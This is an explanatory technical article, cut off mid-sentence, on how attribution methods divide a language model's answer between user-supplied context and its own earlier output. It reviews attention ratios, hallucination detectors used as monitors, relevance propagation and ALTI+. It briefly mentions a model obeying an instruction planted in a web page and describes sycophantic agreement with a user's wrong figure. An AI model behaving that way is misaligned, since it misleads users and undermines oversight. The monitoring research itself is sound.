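# Measuring whether a language model's answer rests on the user's context or on its own earlier output

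## What the user supplied and what the model has already written

A large language model answers a question by continuing a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each new token, it reads the context and its own prior output. The context is the instructions, questions, documents and other material supplied by people and programs, and the prior output is everything the model has written so far. Attribution methods score each earlier piece of text for its influence on a chosen output, and several of them can divide an answer's dependence between the context and the prior output. One measure of this division is the context share, the fraction of the total score that falls on the context. Different methods can give different shares for the same answer, partly because they measure different things.

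Suppose a tenant pastes her rental contract into a chat and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The notice period in the contract is 60 days, but the model replies that it is 30. When she asks again, the model writes its second answer with both the contract and its own mistake in its context.

### One token at a time

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) divides the input to that step into prompt tokens and generated tokens. In plain words, the quantity is

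p(next token | context, own earlier tokens; weights)

where the weights are the numbers inside the network, which training has set and which stay the same throughout the conversation. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again on the longer text. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole answer as the product of these steps. The chance of "30 days" is thus the chance of "30" times the chance of "days" given that "30" is already there. Each generated token is an output at one step and an input at every later one. The model can write a correction further on, but it cannot take the "30" back.

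Attention is the part of the network that connects the current position to earlier ones. It has many heads, each of which assigns a weight to every position it can access. Each head's weights sum to 1, and the head mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. The "60" in the contract and the "30" in the reply are both earlier positions, but markers in the text show where one speaker stops and the next begins, and the network can learn to treat the two speakers' text differently.

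An analogy in *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) helps show why a model's own words matter so much. A person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval she may read the board and add a single word, so anything she wants to keep has to go on the board. A model's token sequence is like the board, and it alone carries information from one step to the next. Working systems also cache intermediate results to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. When the tenant asks again, the text contains a "60" and a "30". Whatever led to the "30" carries over only as far as the network can rebuild it from that text.

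### Sorting the input

Chat systems divide text into messages and give each message a role. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists five: system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages, tool messages from a program such as a search engine, and assistant messages from the model. (OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.) Chat systems usually send the whole list of messages back to the model at every turn.

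| Text in the input | Who writes it | Side |
|---|---|---|
| System and developer instructions | The model's maker or the application's builder | Context |
| User messages | The person in the chat | Context |
| Documents | Outside authors; the user pastes them in or a program fetches them | Context |
| Tool results | A program | Context |
| Earlier replies and the answer so far | The model | Own prior output |
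| Reasoning trace (intermediate text before the final answer) | The model | Own prior output |

An outsider cannot always see everything in the table. OpenAI hides some models' reasoning from users and developers, though they may see a summary. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes how the developer's software receives the reasoning as encrypted blocks and sends them back at each turn with the instructions, tools and earlier messages. The reasoning is then part of the input, but the developer cannot read it. ChatGPT also shortens long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model can still read. If the contract has been cut, no method will find that the second answer relies on it.

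Dividing text by who wrote it also differs from dividing it by whose instructions the model should follow. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions from the system, developer and user in that order, and gives assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text no authority of their own. A web page returned by a search tool therefore counts as context, as the tenant's question does, although the model should follow instructions only from the tenant. A context share can rise because the model read the contract closely or because it obeyed an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page.

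The context supplied to the model can also depend on what the model has already written. The model chooses the search terms, which determine which pages come back, and the tenant asks her second question because of the first reply. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed finished conversations with the model's replies altered but the users' messages unchanged, so its results don't show how users would have responded to the altered replies.

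### Text on the border

Suppose the model first summarises the contract and later answers from the summary. The summary is the model's own earlier output, but its information came from the tenant. This is common in long conversations, where what Anthropic calls compaction replaces the older turns with a summary and can keep the latest ones word for word. Afterwards, a summary line about notice may be all that remains of the contract. A method that classifies text by author would then show that the answer hardly used the tenant's document. That is accurate for the document's wording, but the answer may still rely on its content.

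The user and the model can each quote text the other supplied. If the model copies the notice clause into its reply, the copy counts as the model's output, even though a lawyer drafted the clause. A new message in which the tenant types "you told me 30 days" counts as context because she wrote it, although the figure came from the model. A file that the model wrote an hour ago and now opens with a tool is harder to classify. Role labels alone would misclassify it because it arrives under the tool label, but it is the model's own prior output because only the model wrote it.

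Labels are also unreliable when someone other than the model writes text marked as the assistant's. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains how a developer can supply the opening words of a reply and let the model continue from there, for instance to force a particular data format. Those words carry the assistant label, but they are context. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept such openings, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes agent software. But developers using OpenAI's interface can still send earlier "assistant" messages that no assistant generated.

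In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues gave four models conversations from public chat logs and varied how much of the assistant's side the models could see. In the main experiments, the assistant's turns came from the logs, so the models under test had not written them. Only a supplementary run fed each model its own replies. The main result therefore concerns text labelled as the assistant's, and does not by itself show whether a model treats its own text the same way.

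### What neither side contains

The formula above has a third term, the weights. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) defines parametric knowledge as what a model learns during pre-training, and contextual knowledge as what it sees when someone uses it. Thirty days is a familiar notice period. If it appears often in the training text, the model's first "30" may come from the weights and not from anything in the chat. The second "30" may also come from the weights and not from the first reply. Two shares that sum to one can't represent this, because they attribute the whole answer to the contract, the questions and the earlier reply, however little any of them contributed.

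Methods that produce raw scores rather than shares can in principle leave an answer unexplained. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes parts of the context and measures how the answer's probability changes. It is designed to attribute nothing to the context when the model draws a statement from training. But a low score doesn't show whether a passage was irrelevant or the model already knew its content. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) separates the influence of a passage's text from the influence of the knowledge it carries. In its example, a page of software documentation correctly states that a certain command works in an older version of a library. If the model already learned this in training, deleting the page changes nothing and the page scores close to zero, just as an irrelevant page would.

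Trinh and colleagues then tested whether existing scores could distinguish the two situations. They trained three open models further on one set of cybersecurity texts and held back another set. Then they built reference passages that mixed segments from both, and adapted four attribution methods to label each segment by whether its content was also in the weights. The best method was right about 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They adapted the methods by applying a simple rule to scores designed for another purpose, so the result does not rule out a better detector. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports some success with a different approach, comparing the network's internal states with and without the document. It starts from the same problem. An answer that agrees with a document may come entirely from memory, and the wording does not show whether it did, so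 a model could correctly answer "60 days" without using the contract.

### What "rests on" can mean

Asking whether the second answer rests on the first can mean three things. It can mean asking which text the model attended to. Attention weights are relevant here because they measure how much weight the heads gave to the old "30" while the network was computing the new one. It can also mean asking what affected the output, which requires changing something and observing the effect. Li and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Finally, it can mean asking where the information came from. This is its provenance, the chain of steps from a claim back to the outside text it started from, which can include several passages that the model wrote in between.

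The tokens that best predict a model's next word may differ from the parts of the prompt that give the word its meaning. Nguyen gives the example of a model that is translating "The dog is black" into French and has so far written "Le chien est". Those three French words strongly predict the next word, "noir", so a method that scores all the input will correctly rate them highly, even though the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating a score on the model's own tokens as if it showed which parts of the prompt mattered.

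The same thing can happen with a correct answer about the contract. Suppose the model, while reasoning about the second question, writes that the notice clause gives 60 days, then answers "60". The nearest "60" is now in its own reasoning. The model may well attend to that "60", and deleting the sentence that contains it may well change the answer, so by either measure the model appears to be relying on its own output, even though all the information came from the tenant's document.

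Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sources that cause a statement from the sources that support it. Nothing in the contract supports "30 days", but a clause may still have caused it, if the model used a 30-day payment term as the notice period. A search for supporting passages would miss that clause.

### When reliance is a fault

In the simplest case, the contract is right and the first reply is wrong, so the second answer should follow the context. Small changes to the facts reverse this. If a schedule at the back of the contract cuts the notice period to 30 days in the first year of a tenancy, the tenant moved in last spring, and the first reply took this into account, then the model should repeat "30" and not switch to "60" because she sounded doubtful. If she adds that a friend told her it was 90 days and the model agrees, its answer relies heavily on the context but is wrong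 under either version of the contract. This is sycophancy, agreement with a user's stated view when the evidence does not support it.

In real conversations, a model's earlier reply can cause an error or be needed for the answer. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues describe, a user had received code for one method of plotting data and asked for a different method instead. When the model could see its previous reply, it carried over a setting from the old method and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code without that reply. In another, a user who had asked for references wrote back, "The second one is not working," which nobody can answer without reading the earlier reply. Similarly, when context and memory conflict, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats it as equally legitimate to make the model rely more on its weights if the context is misleading or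 more on the context if its memory is out of date.

An overseer, whether a person or an automated monitor, therefore cannot infer a fault directly from a share. The division is still useful, for example in choosing a repair. If the second "30" comes from the first, a fresh chat may fix it. If it comes from a misreading of the payment clause, a fresh chat will probably reproduce it, and the user needs to point the model to the right clause. Nguyen makes a similar argument about a summary that contains an invented fact, where one kind of attribution points to how the model generates text and another to a particular span of the source document.

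The other reason is that people ask twice to check an answer. The tenant who sees "30 days" a second time will probably feel surer of it. She has some reason to if the model went back to the contract, though the same misreading could produce both answers. If the model only repeated its first answer, the second gives her no further evidence about her notice period.

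## How much attention goes to each side

Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so an overseer who can see inside the model can compute a context share without deleting or rewriting any text. She adds up the weights on the contract and the tenant's messages, then compares that total with the total for the model's own words. This looks like the simplest method, but the two sides are seldom the same length, and a model has hundreds or thousands of heads, which distribute their weights differently.

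### The lookback ratio

To allow for unequal lengths, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared averages per token instead of totals. Suppose the input holds N context tokens and the model has written t tokens of its answer. For one head in one layer, let A(context) be the mean weight on a context token and A(new) the mean weight on an answer token. The lookback ratio is

A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

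and it equals 0.5 when the head gives an average context token and an average answer token the same weight.

Suppose the contract and the tenant's question come to 400 tokens and the model has written 50. One head puts 0.6 of its weight on the context and 0.4 on the answer so far. The mean weight is 0.6/400, or 0.0015, on a context token and 0.4/50, or 0.008, on an answer token. The lookback ratio is 0.0015/0.0095, or about 0.16. The context gets 60 percent of the total weight, but the average answer token gets more than five times as much weight as the average context token. Both 60 percent and 0.16 are correct, so a context share based on attention means little unless one knows whether it uses total weight or mean weight per token.

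The ratio also separates the input from the answer in progress, which is slightly different from separating the user's context from the model's own earlier output. When the tenant asks again, the model's first reply is part of the input, so the old "30 days" would count as context. To measure reliance on the model's own earlier output, one would have to count that reply as output and recompute the ratio. Chuang and colleagues mostly worked with single questions and single documents, where there is no earlier reply. In their one multi-turn test, GPT-3.5 had written the first reply, so that reply was context for the model under test under either division.

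### A detector made from a thousand ratios

Chuang and colleagues wanted to detect what they call contextual hallucinations, statements that the supplied text does not support even though that text contains the right facts. They suspected that a model attends less to the context when it writes such a statement. Their main test model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, has 1,024 heads and so yields 1,024 ratios for every token of an answer. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and gave the averages to a logistic regression, which combines them using learned weights to estimate the probability that the stretch is factual.

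To produce training data, the model summarised 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM collection and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o then judged every response and marked any hallucinated spans. It found no hallucinations in 49.6 percent of the summaries and 67.8 percent of the answers. People who checked samples of these judgements agreed with 68 of 70 on summaries and 47 of 50 on answers.

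The scores below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty case as more suspect than a random sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first three rows show detectors trained on the question-answering data. The last row shows a ready-made entailment model, which other developers trained on about 731,000 examples to judge whether one text follows from another.

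| Detector | Questions, marked spans | Summaries, marked spans | Questions, 8-token windows | Summaries, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Entailment model, same training data | – | 0.55 | – | 0.53 |
| Ready-made entailment model | – | 0.77 | – | 0.57 |

Hidden states are the vectors that the network computes at each position, and they hold far more information than the ratios do. The hidden-state detector did as well as the ratio detector or better on the task it was trained on, but its scores fell more when the task changed, at least from summaries to questions. After that change, it scored 0.85 on marked spans, compared with 0.82 for the ratios, and 0.59 on windows, compared with 0.66.

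The window results matter more for monitoring a model. With marked spans, GPT-4o has already found the hallucination, and the detector only has to recognise it. With windows, the detector gets every run of eight tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked span. An AUROC of 0.66 on a new task means the detector ranks a hallucinated window and a non-hallucinated one in the right order about two-thirds of the time.

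The detector learned positive coefficients for some heads, where a higher lookback ratio went with factual text, as Chuang and colleagues had expected, and negative coefficients for others, where factual text went with a lower ratio, meaning more attention to the answer so far. It needed both kinds of head. With only the 100 heads whose coefficients were largest regardless of sign, it scored 0.83 on the transfer from questions to summaries, against 0.75 with the 100 most positive heads and 0.74 with the 100 most negative. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads tie the answer to the source and the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself. If so, a model that never attended to its own words would write worse answers, and a single average over all heads would mix two opposing signals.

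The detector can also steer the model. A head's attention at a given step is the same whichever token comes next, so the ratios cannot rank candidates for the next token. Instead, the model sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, the program kept the one that the detector rated most factual, and the process repeated until the answer was complete. This method cannot help when all eight continuations are wrong. On 1,000 articles from another news collection, XSum, it reduced the number of hallucinated summaries from 510 to 414. The ready-made entailment model did about as well in the same role, while detectors based on hidden states brought no improvement on XSum. These results are better evidence that the ratios carry usable information than the AUROC values are, because the detector was trained only on CNN/DM and each detector had eight candidates to choose from.

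### A harder test

*Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) retested the method on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 responses in which annotators had marked the hallucinated spans. The responses came from six models and three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. The detectors had to label every token. Ogasa and Arase scored them from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines precision (the fraction of flagged tokens that are hallucinated) with recall (the fraction of hallucinated tokens that are flagged).

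Lookback Lens had the lowest F1 on all three tasks. With attention weights from Llama-3-8B and a window of eight tokens, it scored 20.5 on questions, 0.6 on business descriptions and 0.0 on summaries. Ogasa and Arase's own detector, which uses other features of the attention weights and a more powerful classifier, scored about 56, 55 and 43 to 45 on the same tasks. Results with Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Ogasa and Arase found that Lookback Lens had overfitted the majority class. Because hallucinated tokens are rare, the classifier had learned to label nearly every token as not hallucinated. On questions, its precision was 54 percent and its recall 13 percent. They also say it seemed to do poorly on long inputs, perhaps because it depends on attention to the input, while their own method uses only attention within the output.

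This result is less damning than the zeros make it look, because the test differed from the original study in two ways. First, it used F1, which depends on where the detector draws the line between sound and hallucinated text, while the original study used AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. A classifier can rank tokens fairly well and still flag none of them. Second, the attention came from models that had not written the text. RAGTruth includes responses from GPT-4, whose weights are secret, so Ogasa and Arase had Llama and Qwen read text that other models had written. Chuang and colleagues had avoided this when building their training data, because they considered attention more meaningful when the model that supplies it also wrote the text. But someone overseeing a closed model has to use another model's attention, so the harder test is realistic for that purpose.

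*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) measured ranking on RAGTruth, again with a different model rereading the text. Lookback Lens's original logistic regression scored 0.73, while a network that used the same attention features but looked at the whole sequence of tokens scored 0.838. Hallucinations come in runs. The next token is hallucinated 90 percent of the time after a hallucinated token, but only 0.6 percent of the time after a sound one. A classifier that judges each stretch alone cannot use this pattern, so the attention weights held more information than Lookback Lens had extracted. But Itkin's own detector scored 0.840 on the full set of responses without any attention weights, using features such as word overlap with the source and how surprising another model found each word. On this benchmark, measuring how a model divided its attention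 had no clear advantage over comparing the answer with the document.

### What length does to the figures

If a head spreads its attention evenly over N context tokens and t generated tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/(N + t). The context's total share is N/(N + t), which falls with every token the model writes. The lookback ratio stays at 0.5 because it compares the average weight per token on each side, and those averages are equal. Averages are useful here because a fall in the total share may reflect only a longer answer.

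The lookback ratio has a drift of its own, though. For any head, the two figures obey

ratio / (1 − ratio) = share / (1 − share) × t / N

so if a head keeps a fixed 60 percent of its weight on the context, its lookback ratio climbs as the answer grows. With 400 context tokens the two kinds of head compare as follows.

| Answer tokens written | Even attention: total share | Even attention: lookback ratio | Fixed 60 percent: total share | Fixed 60 percent: lookback ratio |
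|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,600 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Both measures depend on length. Each stays constant for one kind of head and drifts for the other, and real models contain both kinds and many others. The input's length matters too. Suppose the tenant pastes another 400 tokens of appendices about parking, and the head in the first example puts no weight on them. Its total share stays at 0.60, but the mean weight on a context token halves and the lookback ratio drops from 0.16 to 0.09, although its attention to the notice clause is unchanged. This effect may have contributed to the poor results on RAGTruth's summaries and business descriptions, where inputs averaged more than 700 tokens, compared with 400 for questions, but Ogasa and Arase did not test whether it did.

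Length can also make a weak detector look good. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors. The context's total share of attention falls as an answer gets longer, so it could predict errors only because it tracks length. Anyone who proposes this share as a warning sign should show that it predicts errors better than a word count does.

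### Two prompts and one continuation

The context's influence does not necessarily shrink when its share of attention does. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures how much of a prompt's effect remains in a model's hidden states as more text follows it. Xiang took pairs of prompts, placed the same continuation after both and compared the hidden states along it. Some pairs differed in one word, some were paraphrases or translations, and some were unrelated sentences. Because the continuation was identical, any difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts. The comparison therefore isolates the context's influence with the text in between held fixed, which can be called its direct influence. The continuations came from Wikipedia, though the model's own text gave similar rates in a preliminary run.

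The difference faded roughly as a power law, in proportion to 1/t^α, where t is now the distance from the prompt in tokens. If α is 1, the difference halves whenever the distance doubles, as the prompt's share of attention would in a long text if attention were spread evenly over all tokens. Beyond the first layers, trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7. Networks of the same design with random weights had exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5, so training makes the difference fade faster. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, a small research model, the exponent rose from 0.36 before training to 0.66 after it. At those rates, when the distance grows 64-fold, about 22 percent of the difference remains in the untrained network and about 6 percent in the trained one. The difference faded at nearly the same rate whether the prompts differed by a single word (exponent 0.69) or were wholly different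 sentences (0.70), but it faded more slowly for paraphrases.

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference. For a prompt of P tokens and a network of L layers it is

O(P (log t)^(L−1) / t)

which means that the difference is at most some constant times this expression. The proof begins with dilution. A head converts raw scores into weights, and if the scores have a limit, no token can receive more than a fixed multiple of an even share. The prompt's P tokens together therefore get at most a constant times P/t. From the second layer on, there is another route. The tokens between the prompt and the current position have already absorbed a trace of the prompt, and a head can pick it up from them. Averaging a trace that fades as 1/t over all the positions so far gives about (log t)/t, and each further layer can add one more factor of log t. Xiang solved a simplified network with even attention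 exactly and found the same logarithms, so a better proof could not remove them. The theorem assumes that the vectors entering the network's rescaling steps stay away from zero, and it does not cover designs in which each position can attend only to a window of recent text.

The limit is useless at any length that Xiang measured in trained models, as the paper states. Its constant grows exponentially with the gap between a head's highest and lowest raw scores. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the typical gap was 17 to 18, which gives a factor of more than ten million, and the gap was larger in deep layers. For a 30-token prompt, the theorem would constrain nothing until the text reached hundreds of millions of tokens, and the measured texts had at most about 2,000. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents measured in trained models, and it can't support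 a claim that a model has forgotten a rental contract by the end of a long chat. The models were also small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all the measurements used models not trained for conversation.

Xiang then split each layer's attention into a direct path, from the prompt straight to the current position, and a relay through the tokens in between. In the untrained network, relay accounted for 73 to 97 percent of the late difference beyond the first layer. In the trained network it accounted for 41 to 56 percent, though there the two parts partly cancel and the split is only rough. Relay does not require the model to quote or restate anything. The words in between were the same for both prompts, so the difference was carried in their hidden states. This is a problem for the lookback ratio, because a head that attends to the model's own word "days" may be collecting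 information about the contract from it, and the ratio would count that as attention to the model's own text.

When the models wrote freely, the prompt could also influence later tokens through the words already generated. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier that saw only a recent window of the generated text could still identify the prompt's language with 81 to 84 percent accuracy, but it could no longer detect a change to a detail or to the phrasing of the prompt.

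Hidden states can change without changing the answer, so a similar measurement on outputs is useful. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B write 100 tokens of a poem on each of 1,089 animal topics. They then computed the model's probability for each of those tokens after a different prompt. When the new prompt reworded the request, a token's probability changed by 0.010 on average. When it asked the model to rate the poem instead of writing one, the average change was 0.034. The effect of changing the task was strongest at the start and shrank as the poem went on. They repeated the test on four other models of similar size, and in two of them, gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, the effects of rewording and of changing the task did not converge within the 100 tokens. A model's own words can thus become a major basis for predicting the next one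 quite early, while the user's request still has a measurable effect. A hundred tokens is far too short to show whether that effect eventually vanishes.

### Whether attention shows influence

An attention weight is only a multiplier. What a head takes from an earlier position is the weight times a value vector, which holds the information the head extracts there. A large weight on a short vector may contribute less than a small weight on a long one, and vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine these factors in one measure:

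contribution = attention weight × (length of value vector / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

Here the output is the sum of what that layer's heads pass on. Like attention weights, the contributions sum to 1, but a token's contribution can be negative if it opposes the rest.

They tested the measure in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by ranking tokens by importance, blanking the value vectors of the top-ranked ones in every layer, and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. They also blanked the bottom-ranked ones, which should do little harm if the ranking is right. Raw attention gave the worst ranking, multiplying attention by the vector's length improved the ranking, and the full measure was best throughout.

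Part of the trouble comes from attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention and usually contribute little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, gives a common explanation. A head has to put all its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant, and much of it ends up on the first few tokens, which belong to the context. A context share can therefore be high because no earlier token is relevant. Suppose that 0.5 of the 0.6 that our head puts on the context falls on the first token. Without that token, the context's total share drops from 60 to 20 percent and the lookback ratio from 0.16 to 0.03. But leaving out the sinks is not a safe correction, because a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, according to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). Raw attention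 also came last in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's main removal tests, even though those tests excluded the sinks.

Xiang's measurements support the same conclusion. Attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt faded only during a short stretch of training. Before that, the attention measure did not capture the relay, and afterwards attention sinks dominated it. Changing the attention still changed the outcome. When Xiang raised the raw scores on the prompt to offset the dilution, the exponent in a late layer of Pythia-160m fell from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equal boost to the start of the continuation lowered it only to 0.53. In a small Qwen chat model, a milder boost to the instruction "answer only in French" raised the proportion of long outputs entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent. Attention is clearly part of how a prompt has its effect, but it is disputed whether attention weights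 can be used to measure the size of that effect.

The attention ratios may not have to measure influence to be useful in a detector. Logistic regression only needs them to differ, on average, between sound and hallucinated text. If a head's weight goes mostly to a sink and doesn't help predict errors, training can give that head a coefficient near zero. Ogasa and Arase's results fit this view. They ran their detector with raw attention and then with attention multiplied by vector length. Raw attention scored slightly higher on questions, 56.3 to 55.6, and lower on summaries, 42.7 to 44.5. Multiplying by vector length, which clearly helped to find influential tokens, made little difference to finding hallucinated ones. The ratios are still used as features, for example in *LEMON* (2026), a newer method for monitoring misbehaviour from attention maps.

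This defence relies on a correlation established for a particular model and task, which may not hold as well for others. Chuang and colleagues applied their 7B detector to the 13B version of the same model, after fitting a linear map between the two sets of heads. On the transfer from questions to summaries, it scored 0.74, while a detector trained on the 13B model itself scored 0.84. The detector also doesn't divide the answer between the context and the model's earlier output, as the attention weights seemed to. It outputs the probability that a passage is factual, and nobody can recover the fraction of the answer that rests on the context from a thousand coefficients with mixed signs.

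The labels also limit the detector, because GPT-4o marked whatever the supplied text did not support. If the tenant mentions that her friend told her 90 days and the model agrees, the figure appears in the input, so a detector trained on these labels might well accept it. To use attention weights as evidence of influence, researchers would have to fit the coefficients to a different target, such as how much an answer changes when a passage is deleted.

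## How much each side contributes to a prediction

An analyst can divide the score the model gave to a word among the earlier tokens, instead of reading attention weights. Researchers in machine translation worked on this division early because a translation system has only two sides to compare. It writes the translation one token at a time, and each new token depends on the source sentence and on the target prefix, the part of the translation already written. The source corresponds to the context and the prefix to the model's own prior output, with no system instructions or earlier replies to complicate the division.

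### Relevance propagation

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to know what proportion of a prediction came from each side. Earlier methods scored the importance of single tokens, but those scores were not parts of a common total. Voita and colleagues therefore adapted layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), which begins with the logit of the model's top choice, the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. LRP treats this logit as a fixed amount of relevance and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it. No relevance appears or disappears on the way, so

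logit = total relevance in any complete layer = total relevance of the input tokens

This is the conservation principle. Dividing everything by the logit gives a source share and a prefix share that sum to 1.

Conservation doesn't settle how to divide one neuron's relevance. In the variant that Voita and colleagues used, each input to a neuron receives the fraction

α × (its positive part / all positive parts) + β × (its negative part / all negative parts)

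where α + β = 1. Suppose a source word adds 3 to a neuron, one prefix word adds 1 and another prefix word subtracts 2. With α = 1 and β = 0, the source word gets three-quarters of the relevance, the first prefix word gets a quarter and the opposing word gets nothing. With α and β both at one half, the opposing word gets half of the relevance and the source's fraction drops to 37.5 percent. Both divisions obey conservation. Voita and colleagues chose α = 1 after looking at heat maps and finding that equal weights gave no reasonable patterns. Their shares therefore count only positive contributions, and they made that choice by eye.

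Voita and colleagues trained English-to-French systems and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs, all with the same number of tokens. The source share started at 1, because the first token has no prefix, and fell as the translation went on, dropping sharply at the token that ends the sentence. They suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use and makes fluency harder to maintain. The growing number of prefix tokens may also contribute to the fall, as it does with attention.

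Changing the prefix changed how much the system relied on the source. It relied on the source more when it continued its own translation than when it continued a human one, perhaps because its own sentences were simpler. When it was given the opening of an unrelated sentence, the source's share of the prediction fell sharply at every position, even after a single unrelated token.

The training method also changed the shares. A translation system normally learns from correct prefixes written by humans, but in use it has to continue its own imperfect ones, a mismatch known as exposure bias. Voita and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that learns from the system's own translations. They also trained systems with 10 percent of the words in either the source or the target replaced with random words. After an unrelated prefix, the system trained on its own translations had the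 highest source share. Random words in the target raised the source share, and random words in the source lowered it. This is evidence for the measure, because a system that learns from a corrupted source should rely on the source less.

In tests with 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, more training data generally raised the source share and concentrated it on fewer source words. During training, the share first fell, then rose, and then changed slowly. All of these results are averages over many sentences, whereas an overseer usually has one answer to judge.

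Conservation can also fail in practice. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP for transformers, the network design behind most language models, ignored positional encodings, which mark each token's position. Some networks add these encodings to the word vectors at the input, so part of the relevance belongs to a token's position. If the method leaves that part out, the scores no longer add up to the prediction. Bakish and colleagues track position too, but they also add up only the positive parts to get their final token scores.

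### ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called ALTI+ that gives a split for each single prediction. It works forwards through the network. In each attention block, the output at a position is a sum of vectors, one for each token the block reads, plus some constant terms. ALTI+ measures how close each of these vectors is to the output. It adds up the absolute differences between their entries to get a distance d, and then computes

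closeness = max(0, size of output − d)

where the size of the output is the sum of its entries' absolute values. Dividing each closeness by the total gives contributions that sum to 1.

Suppose the output is (4, 2), with size 6, and three tokens supply the vectors (4, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their distances from the output are 0, 4 and 8, so their closeness values are 6, 2 and 0, and their contributions are 75, 25 and 0 percent. The third token's vector points away from the output, but ALTI+ gives that token the same score as one that supplies a zero vector.

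ALTI+ next combines the layers. A translation decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, receives source information in every layer and adds it to what it already holds. Suppose that the source and the prefix each contribute 0.5 in layer 1, and that every earlier position has the same mixture. If layer 2 takes 0.4 directly from the source and 0.6 from the output of layer 1, the total source share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the prefix share is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In a real network, multiplying matrices adds up all the paths from each input token to the output. The source share therefore includes source information that passes through the hidden states of prefix tokens, which attention ratios leave out. The identity of the prefix words still counts toward the prefix share, even when the source determined those words.

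Ferrando and colleagues checked their within-layer contributions against human judgements of which words translate which, and found an error rate of 38.8 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for raw attention weights. The token that ends the source sentence acted as an attention sink. In almost every layer, the more attention it received, the more information came from the prefix. A share based on attention would count that weight as reliance on the source, even though it accompanies reliance on the prefix.

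In a system that covers 100 languages, the source share was much lower for translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. It also fell when Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations. But ALTI+ stops at the last hidden state, before the step that turns this state into word probabilities. A split of 70 to 30 therefore applies to every word the model could have written next. For the tenant's question, it would be the same for "30" as for "60".

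*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applies the underlying ALTI method to Llama-2 7B and to Tower, a family of translation models built on it. Like chat models, these models read the prompt and their own output as one text. The prompt held five example translations followed by the sentence to translate. Earlier examples generally contributed more than later ones, and in the models not trained on translated text, the first example contributed most in over 95 percent of cases. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example, and the sentence it should have translated contributed only about a quarter as much as that example's source sentence. The examples and the sentence to translate both count as context, so a measure that only separates context from the model's own output could give a high context share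 to a translation that ignored the sentence.

### Integrated gradients

LRP depends on a network's internal steps as well as on its results. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that it can assign different scores in two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. They proposed integrated gradients, which depends only on how the output responds to the input. It compares the real input x with a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, and moves gradually from one to the other:

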